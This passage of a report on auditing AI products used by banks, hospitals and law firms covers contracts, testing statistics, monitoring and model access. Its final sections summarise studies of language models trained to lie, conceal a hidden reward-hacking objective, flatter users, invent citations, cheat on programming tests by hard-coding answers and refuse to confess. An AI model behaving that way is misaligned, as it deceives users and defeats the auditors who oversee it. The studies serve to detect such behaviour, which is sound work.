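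Developers may regard even performance figures as commercially sensitive. Schnurr suggests that they share such figures under a confidentiality agreement, and give the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the vendor. The vendor and developer could agree by contract to use a third party. Disclosure to a regulator is harder to fit into the Act, because under Article 25 the supplier owes its duty to the vendor.

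The bank is not a party to any of these agreements. The Act requires the vendor to give the bank instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. For credit scoring, this duty starts in December 2027. Until then, a bank that wants those figures has to negotiate for them.

### What a better contract can obtain

Banks often have little success bargaining with vendors for information. ProSight, an American financial industry association, surveyed banks in 2025. Its *Banks Push for Clarity on Outsourced Models* reports that 70% of banks used third parties to develop, implement or validate models, but only 38% of those surveyed considered vendors' technical descriptions at least moderately good. One risk leader said talks with many vendors came to "a complete stop" when the bank asked for performance data or even a redacted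 validation report.

Banks with stronger contract language were nearly three times as likely to get useful disclosures. Bargaining power may explain part of this correlation, because a large bank can probably get both a better contract and better documents. In an invented example, 40 of 50 large banks and 10 of 50 small banks have strong contracts. If contracts have no effect on disclosure, and 80% of large banks and 10% of small ones get useful disclosures, then 33 of the 50 banks with strong contracts get them, compared with 12 of the 50 with weak ones, a ratio of 2.75.

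Contracts probably make some difference. A vendor that withholds a validation report it promised breaks its contract, and the bank's purchasing staff can point to the promise. But a small bank that copies a large bank's wording can't count on the vendor accepting it. One banker told ProSight that vendors with "a lion's share of the market" may refuse.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers sample clauses that a bank or law firm could also adapt. The table gives its suggestions for the six terms most useful to an auditor.

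| Term | Sample provision | What the hospital can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Release notes at least 30 days before an update, with a right to delay or reject an update that fails the hospital's checks | Repeat its own tests before the update reaches patients |
| Version records | A version history, with new test documents for each version | Match a bad result to the version that produced it |
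| Logs | Comprehensive audit logs, and help with system logs after an incident | Reconstruct what happened |
| Test access | Installation in a test environment before live use | Try difficult cases without risk to patients |
| Incident notice | Within 2 hours for critical incidents and 24 hours for others | Stop using the tool before it does more harm |
| Audit rights | Inspection of premises, systems and data handling on 30 days' notice | Check the vendor's questionnaire answers |

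Some of these clauses need more precise wording. An audit log, for example, may record who opened the system and when, but not what the model answered. The hospital should therefore require the log to include the inputs, the output and the model version, as in the standard record that the Bern researchers tried in intensive care. A law firm would want the same log but should keep it on its own systems to protect privilege.

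The Health Sector Coordinating Council also suggests a clause requiring vendors to monitor their models for drift and to report within 48 hours any fall in performance beyond an agreed limit. This is sensible, but a vendor cannot measure the accuracy of a sepsis warning unless it learns which patients developed sepsis. The hospital has that information, so the clause will achieve little unless the contract also specifies who compares the warnings with the outcomes.

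The sample audit clause has a similar weakness. It mentions facilities, security controls and data handling, but not the model's weights or training data, so a vendor could refuse an auditor who asked to see them. A separate clause requires a description of the training data and the results of bias assessments, which is probably as much as most hospitals could use.

The guide's confidentiality clause includes "performance benchmarks" among the information to keep secret, and a vendor might argue that this covers the hospital's own test results. If so, a small hospital that hoped to share testing with its neighbours would be unable to warn them about a bad product, much like a law firm bound by a DeWitt clause. The hospital can avoid this problem by adding a sentence that excludes its own results.

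### Why the rights stop at the vendor

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. A hospital has a contract with its vendor, but the vendor may rent the model through a cloud company, which may be the only one with a contract with the developer. Suppose the vendor promises the hospital 30 days' notice of model changes, but the developer gives its customers only 14. The vendor cannot keep its promise unless it can keep using the old version after those 14 days. The hospital could claim against the vendor for the breach, but it has no right to demand anything from the developer. The developer may also change a model without announcing it.

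The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, in which the vendor promises to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. American health privacy law already requires a vendor that handles patient data for a hospital to bind any subcontractor that receives the data to the same restrictions. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that may be such subcontractors, but its flow-down terms cover only security and privacy. A hospital can therefore have promises from the vendor and its subcontractors about who may see a patient's record, but none from the developer about test results or notice of changes.

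Banks have the same difficulty. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), written with three other industry groups, reports that banks may be unable to get test results or performance data from large vendors. Nearly all banks depend on a handful of cloud companies and model developers, so they cannot credibly threaten to switch. In some cases, a bank would face legal obstacles even in asking to read its vendor's contract with a supplier. Smaller vendors often do not know what banks have to ask for, which is an easier problem to fix.

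The groups want regulators to confirm that banks need not supervise companies they have no contract with, and to stop criticising banks for lacking information that no vendor will sell them. This would be fair to small banks, but it would also weaken the pressure on vendors, who lose little by withholding evidence if no bank is criticised for lacking it. Two of the groups' other proposals would help more. Banks could report vendors that refuse reasonable requests, so that regulators could see which ones do so repeatedly. All banks could also use one standard set of questions, which would save small vendors work and make it harder for large ones to dismiss a request as unusual. EU financial law goes further and gives banks audit rights over some technology suppliers.

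The AI Act has not solved the supply-chain problem either. Schnurr points out that Article 25 refers only to agreements with the maker of the high-risk system, which may not know all its indirect suppliers. A developer may also not know that its model is being used to produce credit scores. He recommends that each company make agreements only with its direct suppliers, which would then collect what they need from their own suppliers. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had knowingly accepted such a use.

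This is more workable than asking a small vendor to negotiate with every company behind its product. But information can get lost at each step, and Schnurr acknowledges that the Act mostly doesn't specify what suppliers further up the chain owe one another. His narrow reading would also suit large suppliers. The series that includes his paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though he wrote in a personal capacity.

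When better information is unavailable, the Consumer Bankers Association suggests judging banks partly on their "circuit breakers", the controls and contractual rights that let them detect a failing product, isolate it and switch to a substitute. Every professional firm should have these, whatever its vendor discloses. But they work only for failures that somebody notices. A product that has always scored the self-employed slightly too harshly would not trigger one, so the bank has to test the product itself to find that kind of fault.

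## What testing from the outside can and cannot establish

A professional firm that cannot inspect the inside of an AI product can test only a sample of its possible inputs, which are practically unlimited. A bank can submit a few thousand applications to a credit-scoring product, and a hospital can check a few hundred summaries. An auditor can use statistics to estimate in advance how much a given number of tests could show, but AI products violate several of the assumptions behind that calculation.

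### How many tests it takes to find a rare fault

Suppose a tool that summarises patient records leaves out a drug allergy in a fraction p of cases. One randomly chosen test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance that 300 tests show it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
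|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 case in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

The queries may cost little, but someone has to grade the answers. A clinician who takes ten minutes to compare each summary with the full record would need about 500 hours to check 2,995 summaries.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the fault rate when no test finds a fault. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. With 95% confidence, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of tests, or about 1% for 300 tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut used by drug safety specialists, the "rule of 3", which divides three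 by the number of patients.

The bound means that if the true fault rate were above 1%, a run of 300 clean tests would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the product is free of the fault, and Carter and Woolson warn against reading a small trial that way. A product that passes all 300 tests could still omit an allergy from nearly 500 of the 50,000 summaries a hospital produces in a year. If one test fails, the auditor needs 473 tests in total, rather than 299, to put the rate below 1% with the same confidence.

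Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how well a clean result separates a good product from a worse one. She writes about harmful answers from language models, but the arithmetic applies to any fault. With 520 tests, a product that fails in 0.5% of cases is nearly 14 times as likely to produce a clean result as one that fails in 1%. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the better product is only 1.3 times as likely to do so, and the auditor learns almost nothing from a clean result about which product is better. But a single failure that the auditor can reproduce proves that the product can fail in that way, no matter how many other tests it passes.

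An auditor can do better by choosing tests that a faulty product would probably fail and a sound one would probably pass. In Kaur's example, a test catches 90% of faulty products and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. Passing it once is about as informative as passing 4,400 random tests for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases. For the summary tool, such a test might use very long records with the allergy buried in an old note. But failures on deliberately difficult records don't show how often the tool fails on ordinary ones, so an auditor also needs random tests. Neither kind of test is likely to find a fault that someone designed to appear only in response to a secret trigger.

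### Comparing approval rates

Fair-lending audits often compare how a model treats two groups. Suppose a credit model approves 50% of applicants in one group and 46% in another. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists. The number of applicants needed in each group is approximately

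n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.46 × 0.54) / (0.50 − 0.46)²

which comes to about 2,440. The 1.96 reflects the 5% risk, and the 0.84 reflects the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a gap of two points would take about four times as many applicants. With only 500 in each group, the auditor would miss the four-point gap about three times in four.

Few lenders receive equal numbers of applications from both groups. If the group with the lower approval rate makes up a tenth of applicants, the auditor needs about 13,500 applications, compared with 4,880 when the groups are equal. A small credit union may not receive that many in several years. If an audit there finds no significant gap, the likely reason is that there were too few applications to detect one.

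Changing one field at a time, as the bank's validator did, requires far fewer test applications because it removes the differences between applicants. But it measures only the effect of that field. Changing an applicant's stated sex will not reveal that the model penalises career breaks, which are more common among women.

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how lopsided the decisions about a group of a given size must be before they count as evidence. In a simple version of the calculation, a lender that refuses half of all applicants would refuse everyone in a group of four by chance about 6% of the time, so even that result would not be significant at the usual 5% level. If the lender refuses nine in ten applicants, 28 refusals out of 28 would not be significant either.

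### When a subgroup contains two sick patients

Sensitivity, the share of sick patients that a tool detects, depends only on the patients who are sick, so a medical test set is often much smaller than it looks. Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 10% have the disease. A subgroup that makes up 2% of the patients has 20 members, and about two of them are sick. If the tool detects 40% of sick patients in this subgroup and 90% elsewhere, its overall sensitivity is

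0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 90% = 89%.

The hospital would see 89% and have little reason to worry. Looking at the subgroup separately would not help much, because the tool would detect both sick patients 16% of the time despite its poor sensitivity, and a tool with 90% sensitivity would miss at least one 19% of the time. Ten sick patients from the subgroup would usually be enough to reveal such a wide gap, but the hospital would need about 5,000 patients to find them. It would need about 43,000 to distinguish 80% sensitivity from 90%.

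Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a study of subgroup audits on synthetic patient data, point out that an audit can produce the same clean result for at least three reasons. The tool may treat the groups equally, the auditor may have examined the wrong features, or the subgroup may have been too small. They demonstrated the second problem with a test meant to identify the cause of a disparity. The test classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when they gave it the wrong list of proxy variables, it missed all 48 cases where the model was the cause and gave no warning. An audit report should therefore state, for each subgroup, the smallest gap the auditor could have detected.

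Published studies will seldom give a hospital enough information to work this out. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products. Only 77 gave both the size of a subgroup defined by age, sex or ethnicity and the product's results for it.

### Groups that nobody recorded

An auditor can compare only the groups that appear in the records. A single label, such as "lung cancer", can cover several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and a model may do badly on one of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem hidden stratification and shows how much comparisons between recorded groups can miss.

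Their most worrying example was a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the cases it had missed and noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured how well the model recognised patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, rather than the untreated patients for whom a hospital would want the model.

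In another test, a radiologist sorted hip fractures by type. The model detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which doctors are also more likely to miss. For this method to work, an expert has to think of the right categories in advance. Reviewing the model's mistakes, as in the pneumothorax case, doesn't require predefined categories, but someone has to notice a pattern in the mistakes.

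Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried software that sorted cases into clusters by similarities in the model's internal values. For pneumothorax, only 17% of the cases in the cluster with the most errors had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest. The method was much less successful on a set of bone and joint X-rays. A vendor's customer also would not normally have the internal values it requires.

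A recent follow-up, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that customers may not need them. The researchers tested a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They clustered the images using only the model's output probabilities and a description of each image from a separate, publicly available model. A hospital could do the same with a closed product that displays its probabilities, but it would need correct diagnoses to measure the errors in each cluster.

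The model's sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded traits, such as sex, age and the angle of the X-ray, and from 10% to 98% across the 15 clusters. Part of this wider range arises because the method uses the model's own scores to help sort the images, so a cluster of images with low scores will contain many missed cases. But the clusters also led the researchers to a group in which pacemakers were common and the model performed poorly. Retraining the model with that group in mind raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sick and healthy patients) from 70.0% to 73.2% on a small set of pacemaker images.

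Several clusters had no obvious explanation. Two clusters with similar recorded traits differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity. The cause may be something hospitals do not record, such as a patient's exact position. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests another such factor, the characteristics of the image signal. Even without knowing why the model fails on a weak cluster, a hospital could send those images to a specialist.

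### Test cases that do not match the work

The sampling formulas assume that each test is an independent, random draw from the cases the product will be used on. A law firm that asks a research tool 300 questions about federal employment law and finds no invented citations can apply the 1% bound to questions of that kind, but it has learned little about how the tool handles state tax law.

The independence of test cases is easier to overlook. Suppose a hospital checks 300 summaries from only 30 patients, with ten visits each. If the tool's errors depend mainly on the patient's history, the hospital has effectively run closer to 30 tests than 300, and the upper bound on the error rate after finding no errors rises from 1% to almost 10%. The best remedy for both problems is to draw test cases at random from the firm's own recent work, add cases from rare but important categories, and weight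 the results by how common each category is.

Language models are also harder to test because they can answer the same question differently each time. If a research tool answers a question wrongly in one run out of five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have an 89% chance of revealing it. But asking ten questions 30 times each can't replace asking 300 different questions, because the tool may do well on those ten and badly on many others.

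NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the American standards agency's February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI tests, separates these two kinds of variation. It also distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which buyers usually care about more and tests measure less precisely. In one comparison, the language models tested averaged roughly 83% on two sets of tasks. On the set that used simple tables, each question tended to get the same result every time, while results for the same question varied more on the set about logical arguments. A lawyer could learn which questions to avoid with a tool whose results are consistent, but would have to check every answer from one whose results vary.

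The hardware and software that run a model can affect an audit's result. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, asked a language model to predict from census data whether people had jobs. At high numerical precision, it predicted a job for 45% of them, and the rates for men and women differed by 5.7 percentage points, more than the audit's limit of 5. A cheaper setup used low precision, rounded the model's weights and ran different software. In that setup, the model predicted a job for 54% of people and passed the audit because the gap fell to 4.2 points.

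In Zhang and Chu's study, a change of setup reversed a pass or fail only when the result had been so close to the limit that sampling error could explain the reversal. Changing only the arithmetic, without altering the stored weights, reversed none of the results in their main tests. Zhang and Chu do not conclude that low precision makes a model fairer. These results are reassuring for most audits, but an auditor should still record the setup and treat a narrow pass as undecided.

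### Questions the model has already seen

Memorised questions can inflate a firm's own test results as well as the scores on a model card. Suppose a legal research tool answers 70% of new questions correctly and 95% of those it saw in training. If 60 of the 200 questions in a law firm's test were in the training data, the tool will score 77.5%. Without access to the training data, the firm can't tell how much of that score comes from memorisation.

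Firms that reuse the questions from the Stanford study of legal research tools, as suggested earlier, should add some of their own, because the study's questions have been public since 2024 and newer models may have trained on them. Keeping the new questions secret helps, but a closed product often runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor may be able to read the questions after their first use. A careful firm would replace some of them for each test, or get the vendor to agree in the contract not to train on its queries.

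NIST has started a larger programme with the same aim. Developers can submit models for tests on data they cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Researchers and specialists can contribute their own data, and NIST will test leading models on it. A group of hospitals or law firms could use this to compare underlying models fairly, though the results would not cover the vendors' finished products.

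### Outcomes that arrive late, or only for some people

A tester who sees an output also needs to know whether it was right. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but a bank may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Some outcomes never become known, and those cases are rarely a random sample.

The bank's earlier back-test left out the applicants the bank had refused, and including them could change the result considerably. Suppose a new credit model would approve 600 people from the bank's old applications. The bank had approved 500 of them, of whom 15 (3%) defaulted, and refused the other 100. The default rate for all 600 would be 3% if the refused applicants had defaulted at the same rate, but 5.8%, nearly double, if 20 of them had defaulted. The bank cannot find out which is true by querying the model, however many queries it runs.

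This also makes past discrimination hard to detect. If loan officers wrongly refused reliable self-employed applicants, the bank has no record of those people repaying, and a model that also refuses them will not appear to have made a mistake. The problem is worse when the test data record only the lender's decisions. One of Zhang and Chu's data sets consists of Californian mortgage applications labelled by whether the lender approved them. A model with an AUROC of 0.92 on these data predicts lenders' past decisions well, but it may not predict repayment well.

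A bank can get some evidence by checking credit records to see how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. It could get much better evidence by approving a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept some losses and consider whether it is fair to offer people loans they may be unable to repay.

Hospitals have a similar problem because doctors investigate some patients more thoroughly than others. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, and an imaging tool flags 70 of them. Doctors biopsy everyone the tool flags. Of the 30 it missed, only 10 return with symptoms before the audit. The records then show 80 cancers, of which the tool found 70, so its sensitivity appears to be 87.5% when it is 70%. To correct the estimate, the hospital would have to follow patients for longer or give a random sample of the unflagged patients a second examination.

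Few makers of AI medical devices have tested whether their products improve patients' health, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a review of devices the FDA had cleared up to December 2025.

### Monitoring as a longer test

A firm gains new test cases every day that it uses a product, so monitoring is the easiest way to enlarge a sample, and it guarantees that the cases are typical of the firm's own work. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should treat monitoring as a series of formal statistical tests with known error rates. They write that current checks are often manual and sporadic, and measure only average performance.

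They propose first checking for changes in the data. The patients may have changed, for example because the hospital now treats more elderly people. The disease may have become more common, as flu does in winter. Or the same signs may now mean something different, perhaps because of a new treatment. If the hospital finds a significant change, it tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than an agreed tolerance, then looks for the subgroups where it fell most.

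Suppose a hospital will tolerate a fall of three percentage points in a model's sensitivity. The model detected 85% of 400 sick patients before deployment and 78% of another 400 in the latest period, a fall of seven points, which is four more than the hospital allows. The standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is about 2.7 points, so the excess is about 1.5 standard errors, below the 1.64 needed to trigger an alarm in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 800 patients in each period, the same fall would trigger one. The lack of an alarm with 400 patients therefore does not show that the model is stable.

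The hospital can check for changes in its patients without the vendor's help and without waiting for outcomes. Measuring performance does require outcomes, which Dolin and colleagues acknowledge are often late, expensive or unavailable. They suggest having experts diagnose the most informative cases, or using substitutes such as laboratory results, which may become less reliable over time.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that tests 20 subgroups every month at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a month even if nothing has changed. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but delay finding real problems. Roy and colleagues found that an alarm threshold tuned on one synthetic group of patients did not work reliably on another, so a hospital probably cannot just copy the vendor's setting.

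Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure comes from public approval documents up to 2023, so some makers may have had plans that those documents left out. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of American hospitals did monitor their AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those had no continuous check for drift.

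The methods in Dolin and colleagues' paper cover models that predict something, such as a diagnosis or a risk, but not language models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that concentrates on generative AI, found wide agreement that such systems need monitoring but few proven methods or shared practices. For now, a hospital with an AI summary tool may have to rely on staff to compare a random selection of summaries with the full records. At 20 a day, they would need about 150 days to complete the 2,995 checks that give a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in one case per 1,000. If the vendor changed the model during that time, they would have to start again.

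## What auditors gain from access to a model's internals, data and records

More tests give an auditor a better estimate of how often an AI product fails, but they do not show how the product reaches its answers or how its makers built it. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need to see both. Since then, several research groups have given auditors different amounts of access to the same models and compared their results. Seeing a model's internals helped a great deal with some questions and hardly at all with others. Researchers have done much less to test the value of training data and records, although these are probably more useful for many of the questions that banks, hospitals and law firms ask.

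### The argument for looking inside

With only black-box access, an auditor has to guess which inputs are worth trying. With white-box access, she can calculate where to look.

Suppose a neural network scores loan applications from 40 numerical fields, and an auditor wants to know whether small, harmless-looking changes can turn a refusal into an approval. Without the model's weights, she has to change each field slightly in turn, which takes 40 extra queries, to learn which changes raise the score most. After adjusting the application slightly based on the results, she has to repeat all 40 queries. With the weights, a single calculation gives the effects of a small change in every field, known as gradients. For an X-ray with a million pixels, the first method would take a million queries per step, while the second would still take one calculation.

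Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are slow ways of estimating gradients. Others use the gradients of a publicly available model to design an input, then try that input on the closed model. This has worked against leading commercial models, so auditors can still find some flaws without access to the weights.

White-box access also lets an auditor examine what a model has inferred about a person. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tailor its answers to the user's opinions. An auditor could pose as a liberal and then as a conservative and compare the answers, but this would test only the questions she thought to ask. If nothing in the model's internal values distinguished liberal users from conservative ones, she would have stronger evidence that it treats them alike. Finding a difference would not prove that it treats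 them differently, because a model can store a fact about the user without using it.

An auditor allowed to retrain a copy of the model can look for behaviour that ordinary queries do not reveal. Developers train models not to produce harmful content, but further training on a few examples can undo this. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that retrains a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this exposed hidden behaviours even when the auditor did not know their triggers. Random testing is very unlikely to find such behaviours. Nobody has yet properly compared the method with other auditing methods.

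With outside-the-box access, an auditor can read the developer's internal test results to learn which weaknesses the developer found, then check whether it fixed them. The auditor can also check whether the training data leaves out part of the population, and whether the description of the method reveals a shortcut, such as using human raters who do not resemble the eventual users. Access to the developer's code could save the auditor weeks of finding the right settings for retraining.

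Casper and colleagues call both kinds of access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit, since auditors can still have bad incentives. They survey what each technique makes possible but do not measure how much it improves an audit.

### Trading access for queries

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three audit tasks. The "auditor" in each task was a small neural network, which they trained on examples with known answers and tested on new ones. They varied the auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the model it could see, and ran every combination 64 times. A model computes its output in stages called layers. Deeper levels of access revealed the values in these hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output.

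| Task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Queries | Auditor's size, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average decisions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Decision, raw score, three hidden layers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a falsified response, computed from a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Decision, raw score, three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
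| Detect a lie by a language model | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Access to internals reduced the average error in estimating the gap between groups by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the auditor had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger auditor reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Internals helped little because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The outputs already contain everything needed to estimate it, so the main limit is how many outputs the auditor has.

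Results differed when the developer falsified responses by answering a query with the model's response to a similar input that led to the opposite decision. An auditor who saw only decisions did no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50), no matter how many queries she made. Seeing the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and seeing the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it retains traces of the substituted input that later layers lose. Making more than about 100 queries per model brought little further improvement.

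In the third task, Goyal and colleagues counted a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave an average AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers. Access to one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98. On average, each further layer added 0.01 or less.

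These averages combine very different results for different models. Using only the reply text, the auditor scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Full access therefore added much more for Mistral's model, the only one for which extra transcripts could make up for missing internals. Requiring the same level of access for all models could give auditors more than they need for some and too little for others.

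The lie detectors also generalised poorly. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. For one kind of lie, they did no better than chance on two of the models. Training on more transcripts often made generalisation slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors were learning details specific to the first kind of lie. A vendor's claim that its lie detector is 99% accurate would therefore be weak evidence that it catches kinds of lie the vendor had not tested. Such a detector might miss an invented court judgment, because the legal tool that produced it may have no correct answer to withhold.

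The first two tasks used artificial classifiers with five inputs each, far simpler than a commercial credit model. The auditor for the first task also learned from 1,155 models whose true gaps the researchers knew, and no bank's validator has a comparable set. Better methods might also reveal more with the same access. These effects may differ in size for real products, but a comparison of approval rates needs outputs more than internals, whatever the model's size.

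Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate over all three resources. A vendor that will not reveal its model's internals could offer a bank thousands of free queries for a fair-lending test, and the bank should usually accept. But the offer would be almost useless to an auditor who suspected the vendor of falsifying its answers.

### Searching for a hidden objective

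Auditors often do not know what they are looking for. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to identify it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a training process scores a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three teams found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

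In this exercise, a team that had both the weights and the data may have succeeded because of either one, although people often cite the exercise as evidence for white-box access. Skill and luck could also have affected the results, because the exercise had only one model and four teams.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams so they could repeat the search many times. They trained 56 versions of an open language model, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours and four training methods. The behaviours included flattering users, agreeing with users who are wrong and inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained every version not to confess. In each run, the agent could chat with the model and use one extra tool, then had to list ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs for each pairing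 of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not use the model's internals. The best one made the model continue raw text instead of answering a message, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another made the model write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third supplied the opening words of the model's reply (51.6%). All three relied on a second AI model to produce many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these techniques were no better than chat.

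Tools that read or changed internals helped with only some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and were less strongly trained not to confess it. On models more strongly trained not to confess, the tools lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points. The worst tool pushed the model's internal numerical values in a direction associated with honesty, and cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditing agent wasted time investigating them.

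Some tools also found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One behaviour under audit was cheating on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that breaks internal values down into recognisable features found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents become more capable. If so, the results may underestimate what internals could add to an expert's audit.

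A law firm may still need deeper access despite these results. The best tools needed control over the exact text that reached the model, but a finished product usually adds the vendor's own instructions to each question and accepts questions only through a chat window. An auditor would have to get this control from the vendor or the developer, even though it reveals nothing about the weights. None of the agent's tools gave it the training data, so AuditBench cannot show which kind of access mattered in the 2025 exercise.

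### Planted rules and biases

Two other experiments gave models tasks closer to a loan form and a medical exam. For *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no about a case described by ten fields, such as whether to buy a particular car. Each model followed a hidden rule based on one to four of the fields. Some models were also trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and the rest to give none. An AI investigator saw ten cases with the model's answers and had to predict its answers to others, where guessing would be right about half the time.

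| What the investigator saw besides the ten cases | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| The best method based on gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

A truthful explanation helped more than any tool that used the model's internals, but a false one was slightly worse than no explanation. False explanations are a serious problem for a standard audit, which relies partly on the reasons a product gives. An auditor can check these reasons without seeing inside the model, by changing the fields they mention and seeing whether the decision changes.

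Gradients were the only internal evidence that consistently helped. Zhong and colleagues found that the other tools mostly detected which field was being examined, not whether it affected the decision. The best gradient method's advantage was about ten points with three cases and shrank as the number of cases grew. A bank that can submit thousands of applications would therefore gain much less from access to internals on simple rules like these.

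In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in a language model that answered medical exam questions. Some versions tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, and others recommended low doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three internal tools it tried helped it find the racial bias, but steering the model towards honesty made the age bias harder to find.

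Without access to the models' internals, the investigator did best on the models that most often mentioned the patient's trait in their written reasoning. A hospital could find a bias based on that trait by reading the reasoning, if the product displays it. To find a bias that never appears in the reasoning, an auditor would have to compare answers for patients who differ only in that trait, or examine the model's internals.

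Internals can also reveal a bias that a simple comparison misses. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) asked language models to make four kinds of simulated decision, including credit scoring and medical diagnosis. For credit scoring, they removed explicit mentions of gender from descriptions of applicants, identified the pattern in the model's internal values that corresponded to gender, and strengthened or reversed it. If the predicted credit risk changed, the decision depended on gender as the model represented it.

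The method consistently found substantial dependence on protected traits, even where changing words in the text suggested little or none. Cyberey and colleagues then confirmed the risk by changing the text in a different way. A better black-box test could therefore have found the bias, but the auditors had good reason to look for one only after examining the internals. The method shows how a model reacts to an artificial change, which may be larger than any difference between real applicants, so a bank would still have to compare actual decisions to learn how many people the bias affects.

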